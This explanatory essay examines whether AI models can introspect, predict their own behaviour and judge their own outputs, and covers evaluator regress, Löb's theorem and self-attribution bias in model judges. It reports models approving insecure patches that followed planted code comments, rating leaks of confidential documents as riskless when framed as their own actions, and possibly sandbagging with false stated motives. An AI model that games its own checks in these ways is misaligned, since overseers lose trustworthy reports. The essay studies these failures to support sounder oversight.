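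Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that a model can't solve through a general tendency to say "yes". They inserted a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". Only the first token of the answer counted. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The test used the concepts that each model had located best in advance, so the rates for ordinary concepts would be lower. The models also sometimes gave a position when nothing had been inserted. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 63% of those trials.

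Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports a change, and "router" heads influence which position it gives. The researchers combined gate outputs from a run with an insertion at one position with router outputs from a run with an insertion at another. The models gave the position from the router run in about 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate run in 3% to 5%.

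An internal state can also affect behaviour without appearing in a report, so a model's failure to report a state is poor evidence that the state was absent. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), from November, inserted a pain state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be read from its activations at the point where it formed its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error. Without that training, its reporting rate exceeded that of matched control runs in only one comparison, by 2.2 percentage points.

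### What the tests may really measure

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that inserting a concept into a model's activations tests privileged access, since the model can't learn of the concept from the text. But they object that "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that detects anything odd would get the same score as one that monitors its own activations.

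To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was inserted into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often classified these trials as insertions. When the models could choose between a change to the prompt, a change to the activations and no change, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Claude and conclude only that the existing evidence is insufficient.

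They also examined experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict a label computed from its own activations. In one, the label came from a direction in the activations that separated descriptions of wrongdoing from harmless ones. The model predicted it well, but it could have done this by judging whether the text described wrongdoing. After the researchers shuffled the labels that defined the direction, accuracy fell to about the level of always guessing the most common label. For labels based on other directions, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model, so those labels could be predicted without access to the activations.

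Singh and colleagues argue that even a better behavioural test might not settle whether a model introspects. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever their overall size passes a limit. The rule's reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the rule would not represent that state as a state. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words.

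Much of this disagreement is over how strictly to define "introspection", but the practical part of the objection holds on either definition. If a strange prompt can set off the alarm, the alarm is evidence that something is unusual, not that someone has tampered with the model.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might be able to predict what it would do in a situation without observing its present state. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models learned to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, and each predicted itself better than a second model trained on the same facts. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling, and cites later work that found no advantage beyond what would be expected because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model.

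*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) measures models' ability to report on their own behavior without assuming where that ability comes from. In the simplest task, a model answers a prompt and an edited version of it several times each. In a separate query, the model sees both prompts and predicts whether the edit would change its answer. The correct prediction is "yes" if its most common answer changed. In other tasks, the model predicts how often a feature will appear in its output or identifies which part of a prompt matters most.

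Strong models fail to predict their own behavior in some easy cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem whose answer was 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that their answer wouldn't change. On a programming task, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

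Raw accuracy can mislead here. If edits change a model's answers only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which knows how the model behaves overall but nothing about the particular question:

$$\text{skill}=\text{score of the self-reports}-\text{score of the dummy predictor}.$$

A model that scores 0.97 in this case has a skill of 0.02, while one that changes its answer half the time and predicts this correctly in 70% of cases has a skill of 0.20. Across 18 models, skill varied by task and didn't simply follow general ability.

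Reinforcement learning on such questions raised the overall skill of three open models, including on datasets left out of training. Zeng and colleagues also had the models predict each other's behaviour, to test whether they were using privileged access to themselves. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama did. Between Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B, there was an advantage for self-prediction on one task. General ability seems to matter at least as much for these predictions as being the model whose behaviour is predicted.

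In a comparison more favourable to self-knowledge, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. But *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work on predicting whether an answer is correct, in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes fitted to one model's activations. If that result holds, a confidence probe may work largely by recognising questions that are hard for most models.

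### Self-monitoring and introspection

Kammerer and Frankish use a broader definition, under which a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that this describes ordinary self-monitoring. A smart heating system measures the temperature in each room, adjusts the heating and sends updates to the owner's phone. It monitors, regulates and reports its own states, but nobody would say that it introspects.

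Zakharova argues that the mechanism could be identical whether or not the readings are of mental states, so it doesn't help to reply that room temperatures aren't mental states. If the thermostat readings happened to match a person's mental states, that person could "introspect" by looking at the display. This is a strong objection to the broad definition, but Lindsey's is narrower. The heating system's updates could be accurate, grounded and internal, so only metacognitive representation can rule it out, and that is the one criterion Lindsey's experiments don't test directly.

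Zakharova also argues that introspection rules out mistakes about whose state is being noticed. People can be wrong about whether they are hungry, but they can't notice hunger by introspection and wonder whose it is. A model that infers its temperature from a text could mistake another model's temperature for its own, because the same inference would work on the other model's text. The disowned word seems to be another example, since the model took an intention planted by a researcher for its own. One could reply that the planted state was in the model, so the model was wrong about where the state came from, not whose it was.

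Zakharova's most basic objection is that there is no lasting subject to do the introspecting, because a language model's only continuity from one turn to the next is the text of the conversation. The stored activations in Lindsey's experiment are a partial exception, but a system can normally discard them and recompute them from that text. The objection bears more on whether a model can stand behind its output as a person can than on whether its reports are informative. A report can be informative without introspection, just as a thermostat's reading is good evidence of the temperature.

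### What a designer can use

The value of a self-report depends on how often the model gives it when it is true and how often when it is false. Suppose that someone has tampered with 100 of 10,000 conversations, and that a model reports the tampering in 20% of those cases. With one false alarm per thousand untouched conversations, it would raise about 30 alarms, of which 20 would be real. But 100 trials without a false alarm are also compatible with a rate of 3%, which would produce nearly 300 false alarms, and only about 6% of all alarms would be real. An alarm can therefore justify an inspection if testing has shown that false alarms are very rare. At either rate, the absence of a report is weak evidence against tampering, because it lowers the chance only from 1% to about 0.8%.

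Designers can check a model's predictions about its own behaviour by running the prompt. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating such reports as advisory, which makes them most useful for suggesting which tests to run first. A confidence score or a confession that names a fault doesn't need to come from introspection, because a designer can compare the score with outcomes and look for the fault in the output.

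Reports of motives, such as an admission of sandbagging, are harder to check. None of these experiments has validated such a report, and the model that explained why it had said "bread" gave a false reason. A designer can test a stated motive as a hypothesis. For example, if a model says it underperformed to stay below a score limit, the designer can remove the limit and rerun the task.

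## Where the chain of evaluators ends

A designer who doubts a model's account of its own motives can rerun the task and see whether the account holds up. Someone then has to judge the result of the rerun, and that judgement could be wrong too. If every judgement needs another one behind it, the checking never ends:

1. A system should act on an output only if an evaluator endorses it.
2. An evaluator's verdict is also an output.
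3. The system should therefore act on a verdict only if another evaluator endorses it.
4. That evaluator's verdict is an output as well, so it needs a further evaluator, and so on without end.

If all of this were right, a system with a self-evaluator could never release anything. Step 1 is too strong, but the reason depends on which of three senses of "endorses" is meant, and the chain ends in a different place for each. In the operational sense, an endorsement is whatever makes the program go ahead. In the justificatory sense, it is a reason to believe the output is good. In the ownership sense, it makes the output something the system stands behind.

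### What runs next

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to argue against the view that every intelligent act follows from an inner act of considering the right rule. People can consider a rule well or badly. If doing it well required an earlier inner act, which required another before it, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that people often act intelligently without theorising first.

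The homunculus argument is that some theories of vision contain the same mistake. A theory that explains sight by a little viewer in the head, watching an image from the eyes, still has to explain how the viewer sees. A theory avoids this problem if the inner part does something simpler than the ability it is meant to explain.

In the authentication example, the reviewer returns 92%, the harness compares this with the 80% threshold, and the patch goes out. The comparison needs no evaluator because it involves no judgement. A designer can add more reviewers, but the program always acts on the last verdict without evaluating it.

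So the operational regress never starts in a working system. But the fact that the chain ends is no reason to trust the result, because a coin toss would end it too.

### Why trust the last verdict

A reason for trusting a verdict may rest on a further reason. Philosophers have traditionally held that such a series either stops at a foundation that needs no support, loops back on itself, or continues forever. Some endless series are harmless. If a statement is true, then it is also true that it is true, and so on, but no step depends on the next. An endless series of evaluators is a problem if each verdict depends on a further one.

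Using a model's own judgment to show that its judgment is reliable is tempting in AI because a model can always give another opinion about itself. Thomas Reid, an 18th-century philosopher discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, compared this kind of proof to asking a man whether he is honest, since he would say yes either way.

Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) describes a less obvious loop. Suppose someone wants to show that the senses are reliable. They collect many beliefs based on sight, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, check each one, and find that 97% are true. The conclusion isn't among the premises, so the argument isn't circular in the ordinary way. But to check the belief about the goldfinch, someone had to look out of the window. A camera wouldn't help, because someone has to look at the photograph,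 and if another instrument reads the photograph, someone has to read that instrument. Alston calls an argument epistemically circular if using it requires already trusting the source whose reliability it is supposed to show.

The encyclopedia also describes an example from Jonathan Vogel that shows how a source can get a perfect record this way. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each time she looks at it, she notes the reading, trusts it, and notes that the tank contains that much fuel. After many perfect matches, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. A developer would make the same mistake by labelling a test set with a self-evaluator's verdicts and then measuring the self-evaluator on it. The agreement would be 100% even if half the verdicts were wrong. Labels from another model with similar training would make the mistake harder to notice and might only partly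 remove it.

Alston nevertheless thought that an epistemically circular argument can justify its conclusion. If the senses are in fact reliable, people can learn from them without first showing this, and can then use what they have learned to support the claim that the senses are reliable. Requiring this proof first would start a regress. If a belief formed under certain conditions were justified only when the person also had a justified belief that those conditions were good enough, adding that second belief would create a larger set of conditions that needed the same support, and so on. Since people have to stop somewhere, Alston asked why they should not stop at the outset.

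This answers step 3 of the regress. A verdict can deserve trust because the evaluator is reliable, whether or not another evaluator has endorsed it. But someone who consults a crystal ball can give the same answer. If crystal balls were reliable, a track record compiled by gazing into them would show it. Alston later conceded that such an argument doesn't help distinguish sources that deserve trust from those that don't, which is usually what people want to know. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting these arguments has worse consequences than even Alston thought.

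Under a stricter rule, a source gives knowledge only to someone who already knows it is reliable. This rules out Roxanne's method, but it leads to the ancient problem of the criterion. A person needs to know some truths before finding out which sources are reliable, but needs to know which sources are reliable before knowing any truths.

Developers can usually set this problem aside, because they can check a self-evaluator's reliability without relying on its own judgments. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. Sight, memory and reasoning are plausibly basic for people. A self-evaluator for code is not basic, because someone can run the patch and compare the result with the evaluator's verdict. The developer needs sight to read the result, but people already depend on sight for everything else, so this adds no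 new circularity. If only the model could judge the output of a task, it would be close to a basic source, and nobody could check its record without trusting it.

### What Gödel and Löb proved

Mathematical logic has an exact version of the question of whether a system can establish its own reliability. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules that a program can apply. Let $T$ be a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic. Numbers can encode statements and proofs, so $T$ can express claims about what it proves. For a statement $P$, write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". The claim that $T$ can be trusted about $P$ is $\Box P\to P$, meaning that if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true.

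Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that $T$ cannot prove its own consistency. In 1955, Martin Löb proved a more general result:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box P\to P,\ \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

In other words, $T$ can vouch for its proofs of $P$ only if it already has a proof of $P$. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself:

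1. Gödel's methods provide a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box\psi\to P$, or "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $P$".
2. If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi\to P$. It can confirm that it has proved $\psi$, so it proves $P$ as well. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box\psi\to\Box P$.
3. Suppose that $T$ also proves $\Box P\to P$. Together with step 2, this gives $\Box\psi\to P$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. So $T$ proves $\psi$.
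4. $T$ can confirm that it has proved $\psi$, which gives $\Box\psi$. From this and $\Box\psi\to P$, it proves $P$.

Gödel's result follows if $P$ is a false statement such as $0=1$. $T$ is consistent if it doesn't prove $0=1$, which is the same as $\Box(0=1)\to 0=1$. If $T$ could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove $0=1$ and be inconsistent.

Even without these theorems, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent, much as Reid's dishonest man would say that he was honest. A proof from a stronger theory can be better evidence. Standard set theory, for example, proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But set theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the chain of proofs does not end with a theory that proves its own consistency. Mathematicians stop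 at axioms they have other reasons to accept.

A developer can still measure how reliable a self-evaluator is. "This evaluator accepts 30% of wrong patches" is a claim about a frequency, which a developer can estimate by counting verdicts on patches with known results. Bad labels or untypical patches may make the estimate wrong, but Gödel's and Löb's theorems have no bearing on that. They limit what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs, and a language model isn't such a theory, since it can contradict itself in two conversations without going on to assert every statement. A model could even run the tests, count the results and report its own error rate correctly. The theorems would matter for an agent that refused to act without a formal proof, in its own logic, that its reasoning was sound.

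### Whether the output is the system's own

An output can take effect and be reliable without the system standing behind it. The best-known account of what it means to stand behind something concerns people's desires. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, compares two drug addicts. Both want the drug, and both may also want to refrain. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to refrain. Frankfurt calls that want a second-order volition. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The other addict doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, and adds that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants.

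A self-evaluator that blocks some of a model's outputs may resemble the higher level in Frankfurt's account. A person can also have desires about second-order volitions, and desires about those. Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to this series and thought that only "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue" kept people from extending it. He argued that decisive commitment ends the series. If someone wants, without reservation or conflict, to act on the desire to concentrate on work, no question remains about whether they want to want this.

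In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that if calling a commitment decisive only means refusing to go up another level, the refusal is arbitrary. It doesn't explain why higher-order desires should have any special connection to the person (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, 2016). Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XII* make a related point with hypnosis. If a hypnotist implanted the second-order desire, acting on it would not seem free. A third-order desire would not help, because the hypnotist could have implanted that too. Watson's own proposal was that people act freely when they act on what they value. He later acknowledged a difficulty with this view, since people may freely do something because it is fun, without thinking it best.

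Frankfurt replied in 1988 by comparing commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked a sum could keep checking forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once they expect no later result to conflict with this one. In 1992, he added that a person can be satisfied with a desire, meaning that they have no tendency to change their condition. Peeters accepts that these replies end the regress but thinks they fail as accounts of what makes someone a person, because the 1988 reply demands too much self-control and the idea of satisfaction is too weak.

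The comparison with a sum works best when there is no real conflict. As Holton points out, someone torn between two desires has to decide between them, and Frankfurt doesn't analyse what that decision consists of. The comparison is also weak for AI systems because ten copies of a model may all make the same mistake and agree on a wrong total, so expecting no conflict doesn't show that the total is right. The hypnosis example applies especially strongly to these systems, since training produces every level of a self-evaluator. If a trained verdict doesn't make an output the model's own, a trained verdict on that verdict won't either.

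Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, looks for commitment in AI systems without adding levels. People can be committed to a norm that they sometimes break, so a commitment isn't just a tendency to follow the norm. It also isn't a tendency to develop that tendency, since a potential addict has a tendency to develop a tendency to take a drug but isn't committed to taking it. Fleig-Goldstein proposes that a system is committed to a goal if it keeps doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change, switching strategies if necessary. The fewer conditions that make the system fail, the stronger its commitment. Someone who breaks a vegan diet only when starving is more committed than someone who also breaks it out of politeness.

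By this standard, Fleig-Goldstein argues, language models have real but limited commitments. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 would often agree, while GPT-4 kept to the right answer. Some image models draw an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologise, and then draw another. An experimenter can test a self-evaluator the same way, by changing the conditions and checking whether it still applies the same standard, and evaluators with self-attribution bias would do poorly.

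The definition leaves out much of what people usually mean by standing behind something. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, a program with this capacity for winning at chess is committed to winning, even if nothing in it represents winning as worthwhile. The GPT-4 example is also weak evidence, because the newer model may just have been better at arithmetic. But the account gives designers something to test, whereas another layer of approval would only add another verdict whose authority is uncertain.

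### The arithmetic of a second check

A second evaluator can catch errors even if it's unclear why anyone should trust it. In the example of 1,000 outputs, a self-evaluator accepted 820, including 60 wrong ones. Suppose another evaluator with the same rates, accepting 95% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, checks those 820. If its errors are independent of the first evaluator's, it accepts 722 of the 760 right outputs and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. The system then releases 740 outputs, of which 2.4% are wrong, compared with 7.3% before. If the two evaluators make identical errors, the second accepts all 820 and the error rate stays at 7.3%.

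Evaluators built on the same model will often fall between these extremes. For example, suppose that 40 of the 200 wrong outputs contain a kind of error that every evaluator misses. Each evaluator accepts one in eight of the other 160, independently of the rest. The first check still lets through 60 wrong outputs, but later ones achieve much less than they would with fully independent errors:

| Number of checks | Wrong outputs released, independent errors | Wrong outputs released, 40 errors that every check misses | Wrong outputs released, identical errors |
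|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 of 820 (7.3%) | 60 of 820 (7.3%) | 60 of 820 (7.3%) |
| 2 | 18 of 740 (2.4%) | 43 of 765 (5.6%) | 60 of 820 (7.3%) |
| 3 | 5 of 691 (0.8%) | 40 of 726 (5.6%) | 60 of 820 (7.3%) |
| 4 | 2 of 653 (0.2%) | 40 of 692 (5.8%) | 60 of 820 (7.3%) |

With 40 shared errors, the fourth check slightly raises the share of released outputs that are wrong, because it withholds more correct outputs and finds almost no new errors. Even when errors are independent, adding checks eventually stops reducing the total penalty. If each released error has a penalty of 10 and each rejection a penalty of 1, the total falls from 780 with one check to 440 with two and 363 with three. A fourth check leaves it at 363 and a fifth raises it to 385, not counting the cost of running the checks.

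A designer choosing a second evaluator therefore needs to know what share of the errors missed by the first would also get past the second. In these examples, the share is 30% with independent errors, 71% with the shared blind spot and 100% with identical errors. An evaluator that is less accurate overall can be the better choice. One that accepted half of all wrong outputs and 95% of right ones, with independent errors, would leave 30 wrong outputs among 752 accepted, or 4.0%, compared with 5.6% for a more accurate evaluator with the blind spot.

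### Checks that get easier at each level

A chain of evaluators can also end if each check is easier than the one before, until one is easy enough for a person or a program to do reliably. DeepSeek's meta-verifier relies on one such step, since confirming a reported fault in a proof is easier than finding it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to define an endless series of evaluators without running it. An AI called Arthur takes the actions that a person called Hugh would rate most highly. Hugh may need help judging an action, so he can consult another instance of Arthur. He oversees that instance too, with help from a further one, and so on. In practice, Hugh rates a random fraction of the actions, and the system trains a model to predict his ratings. As Arthur learns, it gives Hugh better help, and his ratings improve.

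Christiano called this bootstrapping, and in principle it could let a person oversee a system more capable than they are. Every series that actually runs ends with a rating from Hugh, but the quality of that rating depends on the help he received. If Arthur's advice misleads him, Hugh's ratings will train the next version of Arthur to repeat the error.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each further level of checking is easier than the last. In their experiments, a first-level critic compares two answers to a multiple-choice question, assesses their reasoning and gives its own answer. A second-level critic does the same with two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic with two second-level critiques. Each critic can see all the earlier material.

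Thirty-two graduates worked on sets of 64 questions. In school mathematics, their accuracy rose from 66% when they answered directly to 83% for critiques, 91% for second-level critiques and 94% for third-level ones. They also became more confident and took about as long over each question. In an English reading test, accuracy rose from 49% to 67%, and the average time fell from 18 minutes to 14.

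Much of the gain may come from seeing several attempts at the same question. A second-level critique builds on two answers and two critiques, so Wen and colleagues count it as about the same effort as five answers. In mathematics, a majority vote among five people's answers reached 82%. Across five kinds of question, second-level critiques beat five-person majority votes by 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points, or about one to six questions out of 64. This consistent lead is decent evidence that criticism adds something to voting, but it is much smaller than the rise from 66% to 91%.

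People also judged the work of models that were better at the task than they were. On harder mathematics questions, the participants scored 44% on their own, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 63%. On an English test, they scored 34% and the model 66%. Their accuracy with the model's work was as follows:

| What people compared | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the model's answers | 69% | 67% |
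| Two of its critiques | 70% | 64% |
| Two of its second-level critiques | 66% | 72% |

People did much better with the model's work than without it, and usually a little better than the model had done at the previous level. Accuracy rose and fell by one to five questions from one level to the next, so the results don't show that each added level makes judgement easier.

When models did all the checking, extra levels of critique added little. On mathematics questions that Gemma 2 9B often got wrong, its accuracy was 22.8% for direct answers, 26.1% for critiques and 27.3% for third-level critiques. When both of the inputs being compared were wrong, Gemma still reached the right answer in 13.6% of critiques, 4.8% of second-level critiques and 2.7% of third-level critiques. Qwen2.5 14B did so less than 2% of the time at every level. Even with one right and one wrong input, the two models gave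 the right answer in only 42% to 56% of cases.

These models are small and old, so the results are little guide to how well current models would do, but they do illustrate a weakness in the method. Once an error has reached both inputs, a higher-level critic has to solve the problem afresh to correct it, so its task is no easier than before.

### Ending the chain outside the model

An external anchor, such as a test or a measured outcome, can end the chain even if it is imperfect, because its errors have different causes from the model's. The tests that Qwen wrote for *ExecCritic* before special training made the repair system worse, so a developer has to check an anchor too. But the developer can do this without the self-evaluator, for example by running a test on working code and on code with a known fault.

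A proof checker can reduce what people have to trust to a small part of the system. Lean users can search for a proof with large, unreliable programs, including language models. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the finished proof against the rules of the logic. A faulty search may fail to find a proof, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. People still have to trust the axioms, the kernel and the computer that runs it. Because the kernel is small, they can read it closely, or write another version and compare the two.

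In 2006, John Harrison used the proof checker HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel, which is about 400 lines long. Because of Gödel's theorem, he had to either add an axiom to the logic he used for the proof or remove one from the logic he proved consistent. A kernel also can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. A person has to do that by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

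Training the generator and evaluator together ends the chain of evaluators only if the training includes judgements from outside the system. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the chain ends with the mathematicians who scored the early proofs, provided that what the verifier learned from their scores still applies to newer proofs. In meta-rewarding, the same model makes the judgements at every level, so the chain leads back to that model.

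For work that no program can check, the chain usually ends with people. They may not have time to read every output, but they can audit a random sample. If they check 100 accepted outputs and find 7 wrong, the true error rate among accepted outputs is probably between about 3% and 14%. The audit gives the team independent evidence for deciding whether to keep using the self-evaluator, though it doesn't remove errors from the outputs that nobody read.

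Auditors make mistakes too, but correcting them may matter less at each further level. Suppose that 7.3% of accepted outputs are wrong and that auditors miss 24% of the wrong ones. With a large sample, they would report an error rate of about 5.5%, which is about 1.8 points too low. A more careful audit of their work might find that they miss 20%. Correcting for this would raise the estimate to about 6.9%, about 0.4 points below the true rate. A third audit could reduce this gap further, but few decisions would depend on the difference.

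This works only if a careful auditor can recognise the errors that a hurried one missed. If a patch contains a fault that none of the auditors understands, each new audit will confirm the last one and the estimate will stay too low.

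## Where to place the check

When nobody audits an output and no test covers it, the self-evaluator's verdict determines what happens next. A designer can ask for that verdict in the same reply as the output, in a later turn of the conversation, in a fresh context with the same model, or from a different model.

| Placement | What the evaluator can see | Main source of bias | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
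| Same reply | Everything the generator saw and wrote | Leniency towards what it has just written | A few tokens |
| Later turn | The conversation, often without the hidden reasoning | The same leniency | A short question and answer |
| Fresh context, same model | Only what the designer passes on | Preference for its own kind of text, and shared blind spots | Reading the material again |
| Different model | Only what the designer passes on | Its own preferences and gaps in ability | Reading the material again, and running a second model |

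Checking in the same context can take much less processing than checking in a fresh one. Suppose an agent has worked through 100,000 tokens of files and commands before it finishes a patch. The system can store the activations from that work, so a follow-up question adds little more than its own tokens to process. A fresh context can't reuse those activations. If the designer passes on only the bug description and the patch, the check may require processing 5,000 tokens, but passing on the whole record means processing all 100,000 again.

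### The same action in different places

The main evidence on placement comes from Khullar and colleagues' experiments on self-attribution bias, which tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated the same text in each position, so differences in style or quality can't explain differences in the ratings.

The code-correctness test used real software bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix. The AUROC was 0.99 when patches were scored in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. This means that a failing patch outscored a working one in about 1 pair in 100 with a fresh context, and in about 11 in 100 in the same reply. Because the bias raised the scores of failing patches most, a stricter cut-off could not fully correct for it.

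A fresh context doesn't guarantee an AUROC near 0.99. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also had fresh contexts, but their AUROC was 0.58. Moving the check removes one source of error but not the model's other weaknesses as a judge.

For the code-risk test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that encouraged insecure changes and kept the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the question made the patch look like its own work.

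The computer-use tests produced the most extreme shifts. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, and 0 when the same action appeared as its own. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Ratings also shifted when the models judged actions they had not produced, in a set of 200 situations, half involving phishing or scam emails. The conversation's format alone can therefore have some effect on ratings.

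Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches in the same formats to find out how much of the bias came from the format. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 wherever the patch appeared. A developer who tested a follow-up question on another model's stored patches could therefore expect an AUROC of 0.99 and get about 0.9 in use. Claude Sonnet 4 also did no better than GPT-5 did with a fresh context, which suggests that a fresh context is enough to deal with this bias.

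Average risk ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the patch's author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges scored texts labelled as their own above texts labelled as another's, and six both raised scores for their own label and lowered scores for the other. The two results may still be compatible, since an effect can be consistent and smaller than half a point. Those judges also scored qualities such as originality, where a label may have more influence than it does on whether code is insecure. Designers can leave out the label without losing anything, so they don't have to settle the question.

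Khullar and colleagues also varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget on the code-risk task and found no consistent change in the bias. They compare the bias to people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it, but they haven't identified the mechanism. Their tasks were short, so the size of the bias in an agent that works for hours is unknown.

### Preferring one's own text

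Self-preference, in which a model favours its own text over someone else's, differs from self-attribution bias. It can occur in a fresh context with no sign of authorship, so moving the check there doesn't remove it.

A model may prefer its own text because that text is better, and a strong model that ranks its own answer first will often be right. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers. Khullar and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and others that found self-preference did most harm when the judge's own answer was wrong.

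Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Real quality doesn't explain this result either. An earlier round of the project suggests how it might happen. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 that was crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. A model that favors crowded charts will tend to both draw and choose them, even without recognizing its own.

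Another explanation is that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that three models could pick out their own outputs more often than chance. When fine-tuning made recognition better or worse, self-preference rose or fell roughly in proportion. This is stronger evidence than a correlation among models that had not been fine-tuned, though fine-tuning may also have changed something else that affects both recognition and self-preference. To guard against that, they also fine-tuned models on other properties of the text.

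A judge could also prefer its own text because the text is familiar, without recognising it as its own. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity because it consists of words the model rated as likely. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that judges favoured low-perplexity text whether or not they had written it. If familiarity explains the preference, a judge would also favour an answer from another source that was worded like its own.

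If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference would disappear among equally familiar texts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a ratio where 1 means no self-preference. In the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.03 for health questions, which is almost no self-preference, but 1.48 for programming, so familiarity can't fully explain the programming result. The ratio was 1.88 for code that the judges identified as their own and lower for code they had written but didn't identify as theirs. That fits the recognition account, but a judge might also identify code as its own because it rates the code highly.

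It is unclear whether better models have less of this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models did not show less self-preference and sometimes showed more. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, judges' preference for their own unlabelled texts mostly disappeared when the analysis excluded two judges that were poor at telling good texts from bad.

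Self-preference matters most when a system chooses between its own work and someone else's. If every output comes from the same generator and self-preference adds one point to each score, the designer can cancel the bias by raising the cut-off by one point. If it adds more to wrong answers than to right ones, as the work by Chen and others suggests it might, it also makes the ranking less accurate.

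Using a different model as the judge helps with self-preference only if the new judge doesn't share the old one's preferences. Khullar and colleagues cite evidence that judges also favour models from their own family. A judge from another family may also share fewer errors with the generator, but a weaker judge can miss more errors than its independence helps it catch.

### What a fresh reader lacks

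Keeping the check in the conversation gives the evaluator access to information it may need. Suppose a user mentions early on that a client's software accepts only an old date format. The agent writes a patch using that format, and a reviewer who sees only the patch rejects it as outdated. An evaluator in the original conversation would have the user's explanation, along with any traces of the model's earlier plans in its stored activations.

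A designer can give a fresh reviewer the missing instruction without giving it the whole conversation. Deciding what else to include is harder, because the agent's messages may correctly explain a strange choice or merely excuse it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents both use a separate model call to approve risky actions, but the companies made different decisions about what to include in it.

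### Approval checks in Claude Code

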